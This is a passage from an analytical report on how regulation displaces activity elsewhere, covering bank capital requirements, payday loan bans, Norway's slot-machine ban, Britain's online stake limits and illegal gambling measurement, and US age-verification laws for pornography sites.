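The total is higher than the earlier third partly because they assumed the original cut was 5.7%, the bottom of their earlier range. With a cut of 8%, the same extra lending by branches would have offset about 31% of the cut.

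A branch responded more strongly to a higher minimum at its sister bank than to one at competing banks, about twice as strongly in the more precise versions of the analysis. Branches lent more when a sister bank's minimum rose but did not cut back when it fell, so a temporary rule might move business permanently. But this asymmetry did not hold up when the small sample was divided further.

They found no evidence that companies replaced bank loans by issuing bonds or shares. That may be true only in normal times. During the financial crisis of 2007–09, when many banks were shrinking at once, American companies with access to the bond market did borrow there instead.

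### Reciprocity

Under reciprocity, a foreign regulator applies the host country's requirement to its own banks' lending there. If Britain raises its minimum by one point, the German regulator asks German banks to hold one more point of capital against their British loans, including those made through branches. Basel III, the agreement that followed the crisis, includes this arrangement for an extra layer of capital that regulators can raise in booms and lower in recessions.

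The breakdown by type of branch strengthens the case for reciprocity, which covers both competition and loans moved between sister companies. Britain could have stopped foreign banks from moving loans between sister companies by allowing each bank either a branch or a subsidiary, but not both. That would have dealt with at most the 12.9% in the table, because the rest came from competition.

Under reciprocity, foreign regulators have to match increases only up to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. If Britain raised its requirement by 5 points, foreign branches would still have a 2.5-point advantage. The estimates also predate this arrangement, so they show the size of the gap that reciprocity should close but not how well it does so. Some lending might move instead to lenders with no capital requirement to match.

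### Leveraged loans and the banks behind the non-banks

In the United States, some lending did move to companies that are not banks. In 2013 bank regulators issued guidance meant to restrain leveraged loans, which go to companies that already have heavy debts. Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, found that the guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, and only after regulators clarified it in 2014. An evaluator who compared lending just before and after the original guidance would therefore have concluded that it did little.

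Leveraged lending then moved to non-banks. Kim and colleagues did not find that these lenders had looser standards, which is some evidence that the loans did not become riskier when they moved. But non-banks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund the new loans, so the banks may have taken back some of the risk that the regulators wanted them to shed.

How much of the risk returned to banks depends on who loses money first. Suppose a non-bank makes a $100 loan with $70 borrowed from a bank and $30 of its own, and has no other assets. If the loan loses $20, the non-bank bears all of it. If the loan loses $50, the non-bank loses its $30 and the bank loses $20, instead of the $50 the bank would have lost by making the loan itself. The bank therefore shares only in large losses, which matter most in a crisis.

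Data on leveraged loans alone would not show banks funding the non-banks that make them, because a bank's loan to a non-bank is recorded as a different kind of lending. Even with records of both kinds, it is hard to prove that the borrowed money paid for the leveraged loans. An evaluator would want to know whether the non-banks whose leveraged lending grew most also borrowed most from banks.

### Payday loans and pawnshops

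A payday loan is a small cash advance against the borrower's next pay. A typical fee is $15 for every $100 borrowed for two weeks, which comes to nearly 400% a year. Several American states have banned these loans or capped interest so low that lenders leave. Bhutta, Goldin and Homonoff (2016), in *Consumer Borrowing After Payday Loan Bans*, used national surveys of about 45,000 households each, taken in January 2009 and June 2011. Arizona, Montana and New Hampshire brought in bans or low caps between the two surveys. The study used difference-in-differences, comparing the change over time in these states with the change in states that kept the same laws.

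The bans reduced the proportion of households that had used a payday loan in the past year by 2.8 percentage points, or 88%. The proportion that had used a pawnshop rose by 1.6 points, or 60%. Households did not shift to rent-to-own shops, which sell furniture and appliances on costly credit. A separate set of credit records showed no increase in credit-card debt or ordinary consumer loans.

The displaced share depends on what the evaluator counts. Dividing 1.6 by 2.8 gives a displaced share of 0.57. But the proportion of households using any of the three kinds of costly credit hardly changed, which suggests a share near 1. Both results can hold because a household that gave up payday loans but already used a pawnshop still counts as a user of costly credit.

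The share is much lower when measured in dollars. The average payday loan is about $375 and the average pawn loan about $100. If households took out the same number of each, pawn loans replaced about 15% of the money. Bhutta and colleagues could not check this because the surveys did not record how much people borrowed or how often.

Their evidence for displacement is also weaker than the main figures suggest. Without Arizona, the largest of the three states, the estimates are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Only one survey was done before the bans, so they could not check whether payday and pawn borrowing had been following parallel trends. Credit-card debt, unemployment and income, which they checked instead, had moved similarly.

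The recession is another possible explanation. After the bans, people who used costly credit were more likely to say they needed it because they had lost income. A ban could cause this by discouraging less urgent borrowing, but so could a worse slump in Arizona that the controls for unemployment and income did not capture.

The surveys had the advantage of following households instead of shops. McKernan, Ratcliffe and Kuehn (2010) point out in *Prohibitions, Price Caps, and Disclosures* that closing payday shops does not stop residents from borrowing online or in the next state. They found that bans were associated with only 35% less payday borrowing, while Bhutta and colleagues, using different data, found 88% less. Counting licensed shops would probably have shown a larger fall than either estimate.

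### When a displaced loan is a displaced harm

Capital requirements exist to make bank failures rarer and less costly, but the British studies measured lending. In a comment published with the follow-up, the economist Ester Faia objects that such rules are not meant to curb credit growth, which need not be dangerous if the loans are safe.

A simple example shows how far the two measures can diverge. A bank has £100 of loans and £11 of capital, and its minimum rises from 11% to 12%. Instead of raising capital, it cuts its loans to £91.70, and a branch with 8% capital takes over a third of the difference, about £2.80. The two lenders now have £94.40 of loans and £11.20 of capital, or 11.9%. A third of the lending cut has moved to the branch, but the average capital ratio is still close to the regulator's 12%. That average would give too optimistic a picture if the riskiest borrowers moved.

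It is uncertain whether payday lending was harmful in the first place. Bhutta and colleagues cite research linking access to these loans with trouble paying bills and postponed medical care, and other research linking it with fewer home foreclosures. Their own evidence of distress is weak. Banks closed slightly more customers' accounts after the bans, usually a sign of repeated overdrafts, but the effect was significant only at the 10% level and was not significant in the 2013 survey.

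*Payday borrowing and household outcomes* finds that, among households in states where payday lending was illegal, those that lost access to the loans borrowed $136 a month less than comparable households. They also bounced 17% fewer cheques and consumed 3% more, and the gains lasted for over a year. By contrast, Marginal Revolution's *Banning Payday Loans Harms Borrowers* (2021) describes a model in which bans make borrowers worse off, judged by their own long-run preferences. If the model is right, the ban itself does harm, and pawnshops that replace some of the lost credit may reduce that harm.

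The effect may also differ between households. Dobridge's *For Better and for Worse?* (2016) found that payday loans helped families keep up their spending after hurricanes and blizzards. A pawnshop loan might be much better than no loan for such a family, but it could prolong the same debt problem for someone who borrows every month. A survey that records only whether a household used a pawnshop counts each as a displaced borrower.

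## Gambling limits in Norway and Britain

Norway removed the slot machines from its shops, shopping centres and bus stations at the end of June 2007. Players could still switch to bingo halls or foreign gambling websites, but few seem to have done so. Britain capped stakes on online slots in 2025. The outcome there is much less clear, because players who want to bet more can use illegal websites, which publish no accounts.

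### Norway after the slot machines

In 2001 more than 100 private companies ran about 19,000 slot machines in Norway. As concern about gambling addiction grew, the government decided to give a state-owned company, Norsk Tipping, a monopoly on them. The private companies sued and lost. In July 2006, while the case was still running, the government stopped the machines from taking banknotes, and a year later it removed them. Norsk Tipping's replacements arrived mainly from 2009. There were about a fifth as many machines, and players needed a personal card that limited their losses.

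Lund (2009), in *Gambling Behaviour and the Prevalence of Gambling Problems in Adult EGM Gamblers*, surveyed 1,293 adults who had played the old machines, once before the ban and once after. After the ban, fewer of them gambled, those who did gambled less often, and gambling problems declined. Even the most active players cut back. Lund found no sign of an illegal market in machines or of players switching to other games. Players also played other games less, which would be a diffusion of benefits.

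Both surveys took place in 2007, so the second came within six months of the ban and could not detect a slower move to other gambling. Lund also followed only people who had been playing the machines. Some of them would have cut back even without the ban, because people's gambling goes up and down.

*Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation* (Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen, 2021) covered a much longer period. It combined telephone surveys that asked a new sample of about 2,000 Norwegians each year which games they had played in the past twelve months. The table gives the average participation that the paper's statistical model predicts for each period.

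| Gambled in the past year on | 2005–07 | 2008–13 | 2014–18 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slot machines or their replacements | 18.7% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Games in bingo halls | 1.7% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Foreign websites | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| Any game | 82.1% | 76.3% | 72.7% |

After the ban, slot-machine play fell by 17.2 points, while bingo halls and foreign websites gained 0.6 points each. If all the extra players had come from the machines, the displaced share would be about 0.07. The rise in bingo was mostly among women, and Engebø and colleagues note that bingo halls had kept games much like the old machines.

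The displaced share is probably larger when measured in money. Gambling companies took in 11.7 billion kroner in 2005 after paying out winnings, and 45% of that, about 5.3 billion, came from slot machines. By 2008 the machines were gone, but total revenue had fallen by only 3.8 billion. Revenue from other games must therefore have grown by about 1.5 billion, which gives a displaced share of 0.28 if none of that growth would have happened anyway. Some of it surely would have, if only through inflation, but the total may leave out money that Norwegians lost on foreign websites.

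Calls to the national helpline for problem gamblers fell by 69%, from 2,100 in 2005 to 657 in 2008. That is more than the slot machines' share of revenue, so the machines may have caused more harm per krone than other games. But the number of calls also depends on how many people with a problem decide to call, and the public argument about the machines in 2005 may have encouraged them to. Surveys show a smaller drop. The proportion of adults with at least a moderate risk of problem gambling was 5.5% in 2005, 3.6% in 2008 and 4.4% in 2010, though the surveys did not all use the same methods.

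### The heaviest players

*Changes in Norwegian Gambling Habits*, by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, is less encouraging. SINTEF surveyed the population before and after the ban and found no significant change in the prevalence of gambling among people with a gambling problem. When it followed up with some participants in 2009, about half of the slot-machine users it interviewed had stopped gambling or cut back a lot, while the other half gambled as much as before or more.

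That second half is the best evidence of displacement in Norway, but it comes from telephone interviews with 48 people, 29 of whom said they had a gambling problem. SINTEF's sample therefore overrepresents heavy players, while Lund's covered slot players in general. Both could be right if most casual players gave up and many addicted ones did not. Displacement would then involve a small share of players but a much larger share of the harm. However, Lund found that even highly involved players cut back, which conflicts with SINTEF's findings. Lund's second survey came within months of the ban and SINTEF's interviews two years after it, so some players may have found a substitute in between.

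*After the Ban of Slot Machines in Norway* (2013) compared 99 patients referred to a clinic in Bergen for gambling addiction between October 2006 and October 2009. Those referred after the ban were younger, better educated, and more often married and in regular work than those referred before it. Most of them gambled on the internet or on a sports-betting game. They also had more debt, drank more heavily, and had more suicidal thoughts and attempts.

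This change in the patients does not by itself show that harm moved from slot machines to the internet, because a clinic's patients can change in the same way without anyone moving. Suppose a clinic treats 30 slot players and 10 online gamblers a year, and a ban keeps 25 of the slot players from needing treatment and sends nobody online. The clinic now treats 5 slot players and 10 online gamblers, so online gamblers have gone from a quarter of its patients to two thirds. If they tend to be younger and deeper in debt than slot players, the average patient is now younger and deeper in debt too. To find displacement, an evaluator would have to count the online gamblers who seek treatment each year instead of measuring their share of patients.

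### What the missing control country costs

None of these studies had a comparison country. This hardly matters for slot machines, since no ordinary trend cuts a game's players from 18.7% of the population to 1.5%, but it matters for everything else. Gambling of any kind fell by 5.8 percentage points in Norway, but over roughly the same years it also fell in Sweden and Denmark and rose in Finland and Iceland. A difference-in-differences estimate of the ban's effect would be smaller than 5.8 points with Denmark as the comparison, and probably larger with Finland. The loss of the machines also can't easily explain the whole fall, because more than nine in ten slot players also played something else.

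The small rise in gambling on foreign websites has the same weakness, since the whole 0.6-point increase could be due to an existing trend. Online gambling was growing across Europe, and Norwegian use of foreign sites grew faster from 2005 to 2007 than in the years that followed. The rise is also not statistically significant in the simplest version of the model, which leaves out interactions between the variables.

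Engebø and colleagues suspect that a later change helped limit the growth of foreign sites. In 2014 Norsk Tipping began offering its own online casino and bingo games, with compulsory loss limits. Participation in such games rose from 1.6% to 5.6%, but foreign sites gained only 0.3 points despite advertising heavily. Norway was also restricting payments to them, so the effects of the two policies are hard to separate. Engebø works for the Norwegian Gaming Authority, which commissioned the surveys, and response rates were low, at 10% in June 2010 and 4% in June 2020.

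### Britain's stake limits

Britain capped stakes on online slot games at £5 a spin on 9 April 2025, and at £2 for adults aged 18 to 24 on 21 May 2025. The Gambling Commission, which regulates gambling in Britain, compares January to March 2026 with the same months of 2025, before the limits, in its *Market overview* (2026). It uses data from the largest online operators and measures spending by gross gambling yield, which is stakes minus winnings, or the amount players lose.

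| Online slots | January–March 2026 | Change from a year earlier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yield | £773 million | +12% |
| Spins | 25.1 billion | +7% |
| Active accounts per month | 4.8 million | +6% |
| Sessions | 202 million | +18% |
| Yield per session | £3.82 | −5% |
| Sessions longer than an hour | 8.9 million | −12% |

Players lost more in total after the limits than before. The Gambling Commission's *Market impact data on gambling behaviour* (2026) shows the same for the previous quarter, when yield rose 10% to £788 million, its third record in a row. Sessions became shorter, which looks like a benefit, but part of the drop may be due to some operators changing how they measured session length during the year.

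The totals are also a poor guide to how the limits affected the people they were meant to restrain. Dividing yield by spins gives an average loss of about 3p a spin. If the games pay back 95% of stakes, the average stake is about 60p, so a £5 cap leaves most spins untouched. Losses among high-stakes players could have halved without lowering the totals if growth among other players offset the fall. The operators' figures would look the same whether high-stakes players lost less or moved their money to illegal sites. The Commission has since ended this series, so the published record covers only four quarters under the limits.

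The Commission's *Assessment of online games design changes*, an evaluation of earlier rules, found "no evidence of displacement" to unlicensed sites. It also acknowledges that the size of the illegal market is inherently difficult to measure. Without a working measure of that market, an evaluator can conclude very little from the lack of evidence.

### Three ways to size an illegal market

The Gambling Commission considers a site illegal if it offers commercial gambling to people in Britain without a British licence, wherever the site is based. The Commission's *Illegal Gambling website identification tool* describes a program that finds these sites by running a list of search terms through Google. The Commission then gets traffic estimates for each site from Similarweb, a web-analytics company.

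In *Illegal online gambling* (2025), the Gambling Commission reviewed three ways to estimate how much people lose on illegal gambling sites and concluded that none was yet good enough to produce a figure for publication.

The dwell-time method multiplies the minutes people spend on illegal sites by the amount they lose per minute. Nobody has records of losses on illegal sites, so the Commission uses rates from licensed ones, where in 2018–19 players lost 32p a minute on slots, £1.12 on casino games, 19p on poker, 9p on instant-win games and 7p on bingo. It weights these rates using a survey of 117 people who had recently used unlicensed sites. About a third of their activity was betting, which has no rate per minute because the data recorded bets rather than time.

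Excluding betting, the weighted average loss is about 40p a minute, so 100 million minutes would mean £40 million in losses. Casino games account for about 70% of that sum but only 16% of the reported activity. Because the survey was so small, their true share of activity could be anywhere from 9% to 23%, which would put the total between £31 million and £47 million. Losses per minute on licensed slots have also fallen by a quarter since 2018–19. If losses on other games fell as much, the £40 million would become £30 million, and if people also spend only half their time on a site gambling, it would become £15 million. The calculation assumes that people lose money at the same rate on illegal sites as on legal ones, and the Commission has no good evidence on that.

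The channelisation method needs fewer assumptions. It compares traffic to illegal sites with traffic to legal ones and multiplies the ratio by the legal market's yield, which was £6.9 billion in the year to March 2024. If illegal sites had 5% as much traffic, the estimate would be £345 million. But both traffic figures are estimates, and if each could be wrong by 20%, the answer could lie anywhere between £230 million and about £520 million. Much legal gambling also happens in apps, whose traffic is hard to count, while illegal gambling seems to happen mostly on websites.

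The Commission did not pursue surveys of how much people had lost on illegal sites, because people remember their gambling losses badly and many do not know whether a site is licensed.

An evaluator does not need to know the size of the illegal market to judge whether the stake limits displaced gambling, as long as changes in the market can be measured reliably. If the traffic data miss the same fraction of visits every month, the percentage change will still be right. The Commission also considers the data better for trends than for totals, and it found no sustained growth in time spent on illegal sites over the 21 months to February 2026. According to SBC News' *Gambling Commission data shows spike in UK black market VPN use* (2026), one of the peaks came between January and March 2025, before the limits began.

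### How another law spoiled the measure

Traffic estimates for Britain miss British gamblers who use a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country. The Commission had allowed for this by adding 30% to the traffic it could see. In July 2025, two months after the second stake limit, VPN use in Britain jumped. It then settled about 40% above its old level, according to figures from Ofcom, the communications regulator, reported in *Illegal gambling* (Livesley, 2026), an update from the head of the Commission's data innovation hub.

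Livesley links the jump in demand for VPNs to Britain's Online Safety Act and to people getting round online restrictions. Livesley does not mention age checks, but the likeliest reason for the jump is the Act's duty to check visitors' ages before showing them pornography, which took effect that month.

Suppose, for example, that British gamblers spend 130 minutes on illegal sites, 100 of them visible and 30 hidden by VPNs. Adding 30% to the visible minutes gives the right total. Then VPN use rises by 40% while gambling stays the same, so 42 minutes are hidden and 88 are visible. The same adjustment now gives 114 minutes, an apparent fall of 12%. If gambling had instead risen by 14%, the estimate would have stayed the same. An evaluator who compared traffic before and after the stake limits would therefore tend to miss displacement because of a law unrelated to gambling.

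Livesley recalculated the trend with a larger allowance for VPNs, once with Ofcom's figures and once with Similarweb's, and with a wider margin of error for July. The adjustment is sensible, but it assumes that people who use illegal gambling sites took up VPNs at about the same rate as everyone else. The Commission has only national figures, not records from gamblers' own devices. These figures cannot show whether more people used VPNs to reach illegal gambling sites, though SBC News read them as showing a huge increase.

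The Commission's enforcement may be the next thing to distort the traffic data. Halvorsen (2026), in *UKGC: 7.8 million illegal gambling URLs reported*, reports that the Commission asked search engines to remove 7.8 million illegal web addresses between April and September 2026, compared with about 400,000 in the whole previous financial year. Search engines had removed 3 million of them. Since the Commission finds illegal sites by searching Google, it may now find fewer of them even if regular customers, who have saved the address, keep coming back. Enforcement probably also reduces illegal gambling, and the traffic data alone cannot separate the two effects.

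### Surveys and bank records

In November 2026 the Commission published its first survey estimate of how many people use illegal sites. Halvorsen reports that 1% of adults, and 4% of those who gamble online, had used one in the past year. The estimate is a useful baseline for future policies, but it came a year and a half after the stake limits began. Britain has no earlier survey like those that asked about OxyContin before its reformulation, or about foreign websites in Norway before the slot-machine ban. Tupikova (2026), in *Gambling Commission Illegal Gambling Index Sets First Baseline*, also reports the objection that the number of users does not measure revenue.

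Bank records avoid some of these problems, since they show payments to illegal sites even if the customer used a VPN or has forgotten paying. *Gambling Commission Open Banking Study Tracks Illegal Gambling* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the Commission found 3,426 payments to illegal operators in a study of people who agreed to share their bank data. According to Gambling.com's *UKGC Study* (2026), 91% of those who paid illegal operators repeatedly also used licensed ones, and 45% scored 8 or more, the usual threshold for problem gambling, on a standard questionnaire.

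Most of these people had therefore not left the licensed market. A player who hits the £5 limit might keep a licensed account for small bets and go elsewhere for big ones, so counting closed accounts would miss most of the displacement. An evaluator would need to check bank records for a rise in payments to illegal sites after April 2025 among people who had previously staked more than £5. These records would miss gamblers who pay in cryptocurrency, and several of the most common searches for illegal sites mention it.

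Stake limits may not be the reason most people turn to illegal sites. *Gambling Commission: Access Friction Pushes Players To Illegal Sites* (2026) reports two main factors from the Commission's interviews and surveys. People look for sites outside GamStop, the national scheme through which they can bar themselves from every licensed gambling site, and they are wary of data checks. The Commission's search figures for August 2025 are consistent with this. "Non gamstop casinos" had an estimated 6,420 searches, while "best casinos no limits" was too rare or too new for Similarweb to estimate. If someone bars themselves through GamStop and then finds an illegal site, that is displacement, but the stake limit did not cause it.

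### Estimates from interested parties

Other organisations have been more willing to publish a total. The Betting and Gaming Council, which represents licensed companies, commissioned a report in 2024 from the consultancy Frontier Economics. PoliticsHome's *Shock new study reveals 1.5m Brits stake up to £4.3bn*, which is partner content from the industry, gives the report's estimates of £2.7 billion a year staked on illegal sites and up to £1.6 billion in illegal venues. These figures come from a survey of more than 6,000 people, the method the Commission trusts least, and from data supplied by the Council's members. The Journal of Cyber Policy's *GAMSTOP Users and Underage Players Produce Nearly All Revenue* (2025) reproduces a press release with an estimate from the monitoring company Yield Sec and the Campaign for Fairer Gambling, which wants stricter rules.

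| Who made the estimate | What it counts | Illegal online gambling | What they stand to gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier Economics for the Betting and Gaming Council | Stakes | £2.7 billion a year | An argument against rules that might push customers away |
| Yield Sec and the Campaign for Fairer Gambling | Yield | £583 million in 2024 | An argument that stricter rules would not push ordinary customers away |
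| Gambling Commission | Users | 1% of adults | A case for its enforcement budget, and for its own rules |

The industry's figure is almost five times the campaigners', but it measures total stakes, not yield, which is the amount gamblers lose. Someone who starts with £20 on a slot game that keeps 5% of stakes, and plays until the money runs out, will stake £400 on average. If illegal sites keep 5%, the industry's £2.7 billion in stakes means losses of £135 million, less than a quarter of the campaigners' estimate. The two estimates would match only if illegal sites kept about 22% of stakes.

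Each side also uses its figure to support a claim about who the customers are. The Council says "onerous and ill-judged regulations" drive people to illegal sites, and has warned against advertising bans and checks on whether customers can afford their losses. The campaigners say nearly all the illegal revenue comes from children and from people who have barred themselves through GamStop, whom licensed companies could not lawfully serve. Writing as the Commission's research director, Haden (2025) accepts part of this in *Why is it so hard to measure the size of the illegal gambling market* and argues that money from self-excluded gamblers is not a loss to the legal market. Haden also rejects lowering standards as a remedy for illegal gambling.

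The Commission has a stake in the question too. The government has given it £26 million over three years to fight illegal gambling, which gives it a reason to call the problem serious. But it also enforces the rules that the industry blames, so it has a reason to find that the problem is not growing. It publishes its methods and declines to estimate a total, which makes its claim of no sustained growth easier to check than either rival estimate. The VPN problem weakens that claim after July 2025.

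According to an industry account in PoliticsHome, Norway's restrictions produced a black market that takes more than 66% of all money staked. Engebø and colleagues found that about 4.5% of Norwegians used foreign gambling websites in 2014–18. Both figures could be accurate because the first measures money and the second measures people, and a few online casino players who keep betting their winnings can stake more than millions of people who buy a weekly lottery ticket. Neither figure shows that Norway's slot-machine ban led people to use foreign sites, and 3.6% of Norwegians were already using them around the time of the ban.

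### The evaluation still to come

The National Centre for Social Research (NatCen) is evaluating the stake limits, along with other recent changes such as checks on financially vulnerable customers. Its methods include interviews and diaries from gamblers, separate surveys of gamblers and companies, and an analysis of data from several licensed operators (Sutcliffe, 2026, *Evaluation update*). Sutcliffe, who manages policy evaluation at the Gambling Commission, promised a report by the end of 2026. The Commission's *Blog posts* include no announcement of its publication up to 5 November.

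Operators' data could support a stronger test than comparing one year with the next. A 24-year-old may stake up to £2 a spin and a 25-year-old up to £5, but they are otherwise much alike. If losses on licensed slots fell more among 24-year-olds, the difference would be a fair estimate of the lower limit's direct effect on people that age. It would not show where the rest of their money went. To find that out, NatCen would have to rely on what gamblers remember and are willing to admit, or obtain their bank records.

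The Commission is looking for a supplier of a large, continuing set of anonymised bank transactions, according to a notice on the government's procurement site, Find a Tender. Such records could show payments to illegal sites rising as spending on licensed slots falls. They will help in assessing the stake limits only if they include transactions from before April 2025.

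## Blocked websites: US age-verification laws and Italy's ChatGPT ban

The Gambling Commission's traffic estimates place visitors by internet address, so it lost track of British gamblers who used a VPN. We can see how much this problem matters by comparing two studies of American age-verification laws for pornography sites. One used Google searches, which also depend on the address, and the other followed individual devices whose home state was known.

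Louisiana's age-verification law took effect on 1 January 2023, and 24 more states had followed by the end of 2025. A typical law requires sites where at least a third of the content is pornographic to check that every visitor is 18 or over, for instance with a government identity document. Pornhub, the largest site, responded by blocking everyone, including adults, in all these states except Louisiana, where it checks ages through an outside company, and Ohio, where it argues that the law does not apply to it. The next two largest sites, XVideos and XNXX, which have a Czech owner, ignored the laws.

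Someone in a blocked state could therefore visit XVideos as before, reach Pornhub through a VPN, or give up.

### What people searched for

Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, used Google Trends, which tracks how often people in each state search for a term. They registered their hypotheses and method in advance, after a trial run on Louisiana. They made the comparison with a generalised form of synthetic control, which estimates patterns shared across many states and does not require positive weights that add up to one. The table gives the average change over the three months after a law took effect.

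| Search term | Change in scale points | Change relative to the counterfactual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pornhub | −33.8 | −51% |
| XVideos | +27.9 | +48.1% |
| VPN | +13.3 | +23.6% |
| "Porn" | +3.5 | +4.3% |

The version published in a journal, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), gives the same percentages for the first three terms.

The direction of these changes is well supported. Lang and colleagues ran 800 versions of the analysis for each search term, varying the start date, the method and the states included. Searches for Pornhub fell in 98% of the versions, and searches for XVideos rose in 98.6%. The evidence for VPN searches was weaker, with a rise in 81%. All the exceptions came from versions that used the date a law passed instead of the date it took effect.

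The size of the displacement can't be read directly from these scores, because Google scales each term separately, setting its busiest week to 100, so a point for Pornhub and a point for XVideos stand for different numbers of searches. In the first month Pornhub lost about 140 points in total and XVideos gained 137, but displacement was far from complete because people had searched for Pornhub about three times as often. Taking XVideos searches as 1 and Pornhub searches as 3, Pornhub lost 51% of 3, or 1.53, and XVideos gained 0.48. The displaced share is then 0.48/1.53, or 0.31, and Lang and colleagues accordingly put the net fall at about two thirds of the direct fall.

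The number of searches for a site can also differ from the number of visits. A regular visitor may use a bookmark and never search, while someone who finds a favourite site blocked may search several times in one evening. Lang and colleagues found that worldwide search interest and visits moved closely together from 2020 to 2025, with correlations of 0.84 for Pornhub and 0.81 for XVideos. That supports using searches to track a site's popularity in ordinary times, but a block could change the ratio of searches to visits.

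Google also uses internet addresses to locate searches. If a Texan searches for Pornhub through a server in California, the search counts towards California, a comparison state, instead of Texas. As in Butts's formula, that person counts twice in the law's favour, by lowering the Texas count and raising the comparison count.

### Following the devices

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026) avoided this problem in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* by using data from Comscore, a company that measures internet audiences. Members of Comscore's panel install software that records which sites they visit and for how long, typically in return for free programs. The panel, whose membership changes over time, covered about 550,000 phones and computers between January 2022 and December 2024. A VPN doesn't hide visits from Comscore because the software records them on the device, and it doesn't change the recorded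 state because Comscore takes the location from the member's details.

Fifteen states were affected early enough to study, but on different dates. Utah lost Pornhub in May 2023, Texas in March 2024 and Oklahoma in November 2024. This can bias an ordinary difference-in-differences estimate, which would sometimes use Utah as a comparison for Texas. If people in Utah were still adjusting to their own block, the calculation would treat their adjustment as the trend Texas would have followed without one.

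Brown and colleagues used a stacked difference-in-differences, which amounts to a separate small study for each state. The Texas study runs from 16 weeks before the block to 8 weeks after it. It compares devices in Texas with devices in states that kept Pornhub throughout the research period, or lost it only after the Texas study ended. Utah is left out. Brown and colleagues then stacked the 15 studies in one dataset and estimated an average effect for each week:

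minutes on a site = a fixed level for the device + a fixed level for the calendar week + an effect for each week before or after the block, in the blocked state only + chance variation

The fixed levels were calculated separately within each study, so a device in Texas is compared only with suitable devices in the same weeks.

They also dated each event from Pornhub's block, except in Louisiana, where the site stayed available and they used the date of the law. The choice of date matters most for Texas, where the law took effect in September 2023 but litigation delayed the block for six months. Lang and colleagues' main analysis counts Texas as regulated from September, which dilutes their estimate of the average effect.

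Four to eight weeks after a block, time on Pornhub was down by 0.76 minutes per device per week, from 1.40, a fall of 54%. Time on XVideos rose by 0.32 minutes and on XNXX by 0.16. Time on all adult sites fell by 0.50 minutes from 6.34, or 8%, with a 95% range of about 5% to 11%. (The averages are small because two thirds of the devices never visited an adult site.)

The net fall was only 0.21 minutes in the first month, so an evaluation that ended then would have found less than half the later effect. The study covered only eight weeks, so it does not show whether the fall went on growing or faded.

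The laws may have partly affected the comparison states too. Researchers at Georgia Tech found age-verification services on more than 500 websites in New York, which has no such law, and on more than 1,500 in Georgia and Texas, which have one. Sites that check ages everywhere also reduce viewing in the comparison states, which makes a law's effect look smaller than it is. Pornhub, the largest site, blocks access state by state, so the problem is probably minor for that site.

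### Where the minutes went

To break down how users responded, Brown and colleagues sorted the 25 most-used adult sites, which accounted for about three quarters of time spent on adult sites, by whether they restricted access in states with an age-verification law. Before the blocks, the average device spent 4.68 minutes a week on these sites.

| What happened to the time | Minutes per device per week | Share of the total |
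| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-compliance: it was already on sites that ignored the laws | 2.29 | 49% |
| Circumvention: it stayed on sites that restricted access | 1.41 | 30% |
| Substitution: it moved to sites that ignored the laws | 0.49 | 10% |
| Stopping: it left these sites altogether | 0.49 | 10% |

Time spent on compliant sites fell by 0.98 minutes, from 2.39 to 1.41. Time on non-compliant sites rose by 0.49 minutes, so half of the lost time (0.49 ÷ 0.98) was displaced. Total time fell by the other 0.49 minutes, about 10% of the original 4.68.

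Almost all the substitution went to XVideos and XNXX. If the errors in those two estimates are independent, the displaced share could be from about 0.3 to 0.7, before allowing for error in the 0.98 figure. Brown and colleagues found no sign that users moved to the more than 200,000 smaller adult sites in the data, where the content might be worse.

The displaced share would be higher if an evaluator relied on the compliant sites' own records. A site that blocks a state records no visitors from it, because those using VPNs appear to be elsewhere. According to Lang and colleagues, firms that complied have reported losing 80% or more of their traffic. If the records showed that all 2.39 minutes had disappeared, the displaced time would be the 1.41 minutes that came back through VPNs plus the 0.49 that moved to other sites, a share of 0.79. The net fall is 0.49 minutes in both calculations, so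 two evaluators can report very different displaced shares for one policy and still agree on its net effect.

A regulator can also use the split to match remedies to parts of the problem. Pornhub's owner, Aylo, wants phones and computers to confirm the user's age and pass it on to every site, even when the user is on a VPN. That could reduce circumvention, but people could still go to sites that ignore the signal. Legal action against those sites would address the largest part of the problem. The Supreme Court upheld Texas's law in June 2025, and Florida has since sued XVideos and XNXX, so non-compliance may now be less common than in 2023 and 2024.

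### How much of the remaining time was VPN use

Comscore does not record whether a visitor is using a VPN. Brown and colleagues infer VPN use from the time people still spent on sites that should have been blocked, and the inference is stronger for Pornhub than for the other sites.

After the block, 0.64 of Pornhub's 1.40 minutes of use remained. Some of this could be people viewing the closure notice, but those visits should have become rarer as people learned about the block, and the remaining time did not shrink. Some could come from devices assigned to the wrong state, but the result was similar when Brown and colleagues dropped the markets split most evenly across state lines. VPNs are the most likely explanation for most of the remaining time.

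Two more things could explain why the other compliant sites kept 78% of their time (0.77 of 0.99 minutes). First, some of these sites legally let in visitors who proved their age. Brown and colleagues think this hardly matters because Pornhub accounted for the "vast majority" of time on compliant sites, but its share was 59% by their own figures. Second, they classified sites as compliant partly by testing them in May 2026, 17 months after their data end. A site that began checking ages only in 2025 would count as compliant throughout, and its ordinary visitors in 2024 would look like VPN users.

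The firmest estimate of circumvention is therefore the 0.64 minutes on Pornhub, or 14% of the total. The 30% in the table is closer to an upper limit. The displaced share depends much less on how circumvention is measured, since it uses only the changes in time on each group of sites.

### The two instruments compared

The searches and the minutes agree closely on Pornhub and less well on XVideos.

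| | Google searches, Lang and colleagues | Minutes on the site, Brown and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pornhub | −51% | −54% |
| XVideos | +48% | +33% |
| Gain at XVideos ÷ loss at Pornhub | 0.31 | 0.42 |

The last row depends heavily on the relative size of the two sites. Pornhub had three times as many searches as XVideos but only about 1.4 times as many minutes in the Comscore panel. If we apply Lang and colleagues' percentages to the minutes, Pornhub loses 51% of 1.40, or 0.71, and XVideos gains 48.1% of 0.97, or 0.47, so the displaced share is 0.65. Treating scale points as searches gives 27.9 ÷ 33.8, or 0.82. The same search results therefore give a displaced share of 0.31, 0.65 or 0.82, depending on how the two sites are weighted, and Google Trends doesn't provide that weight.

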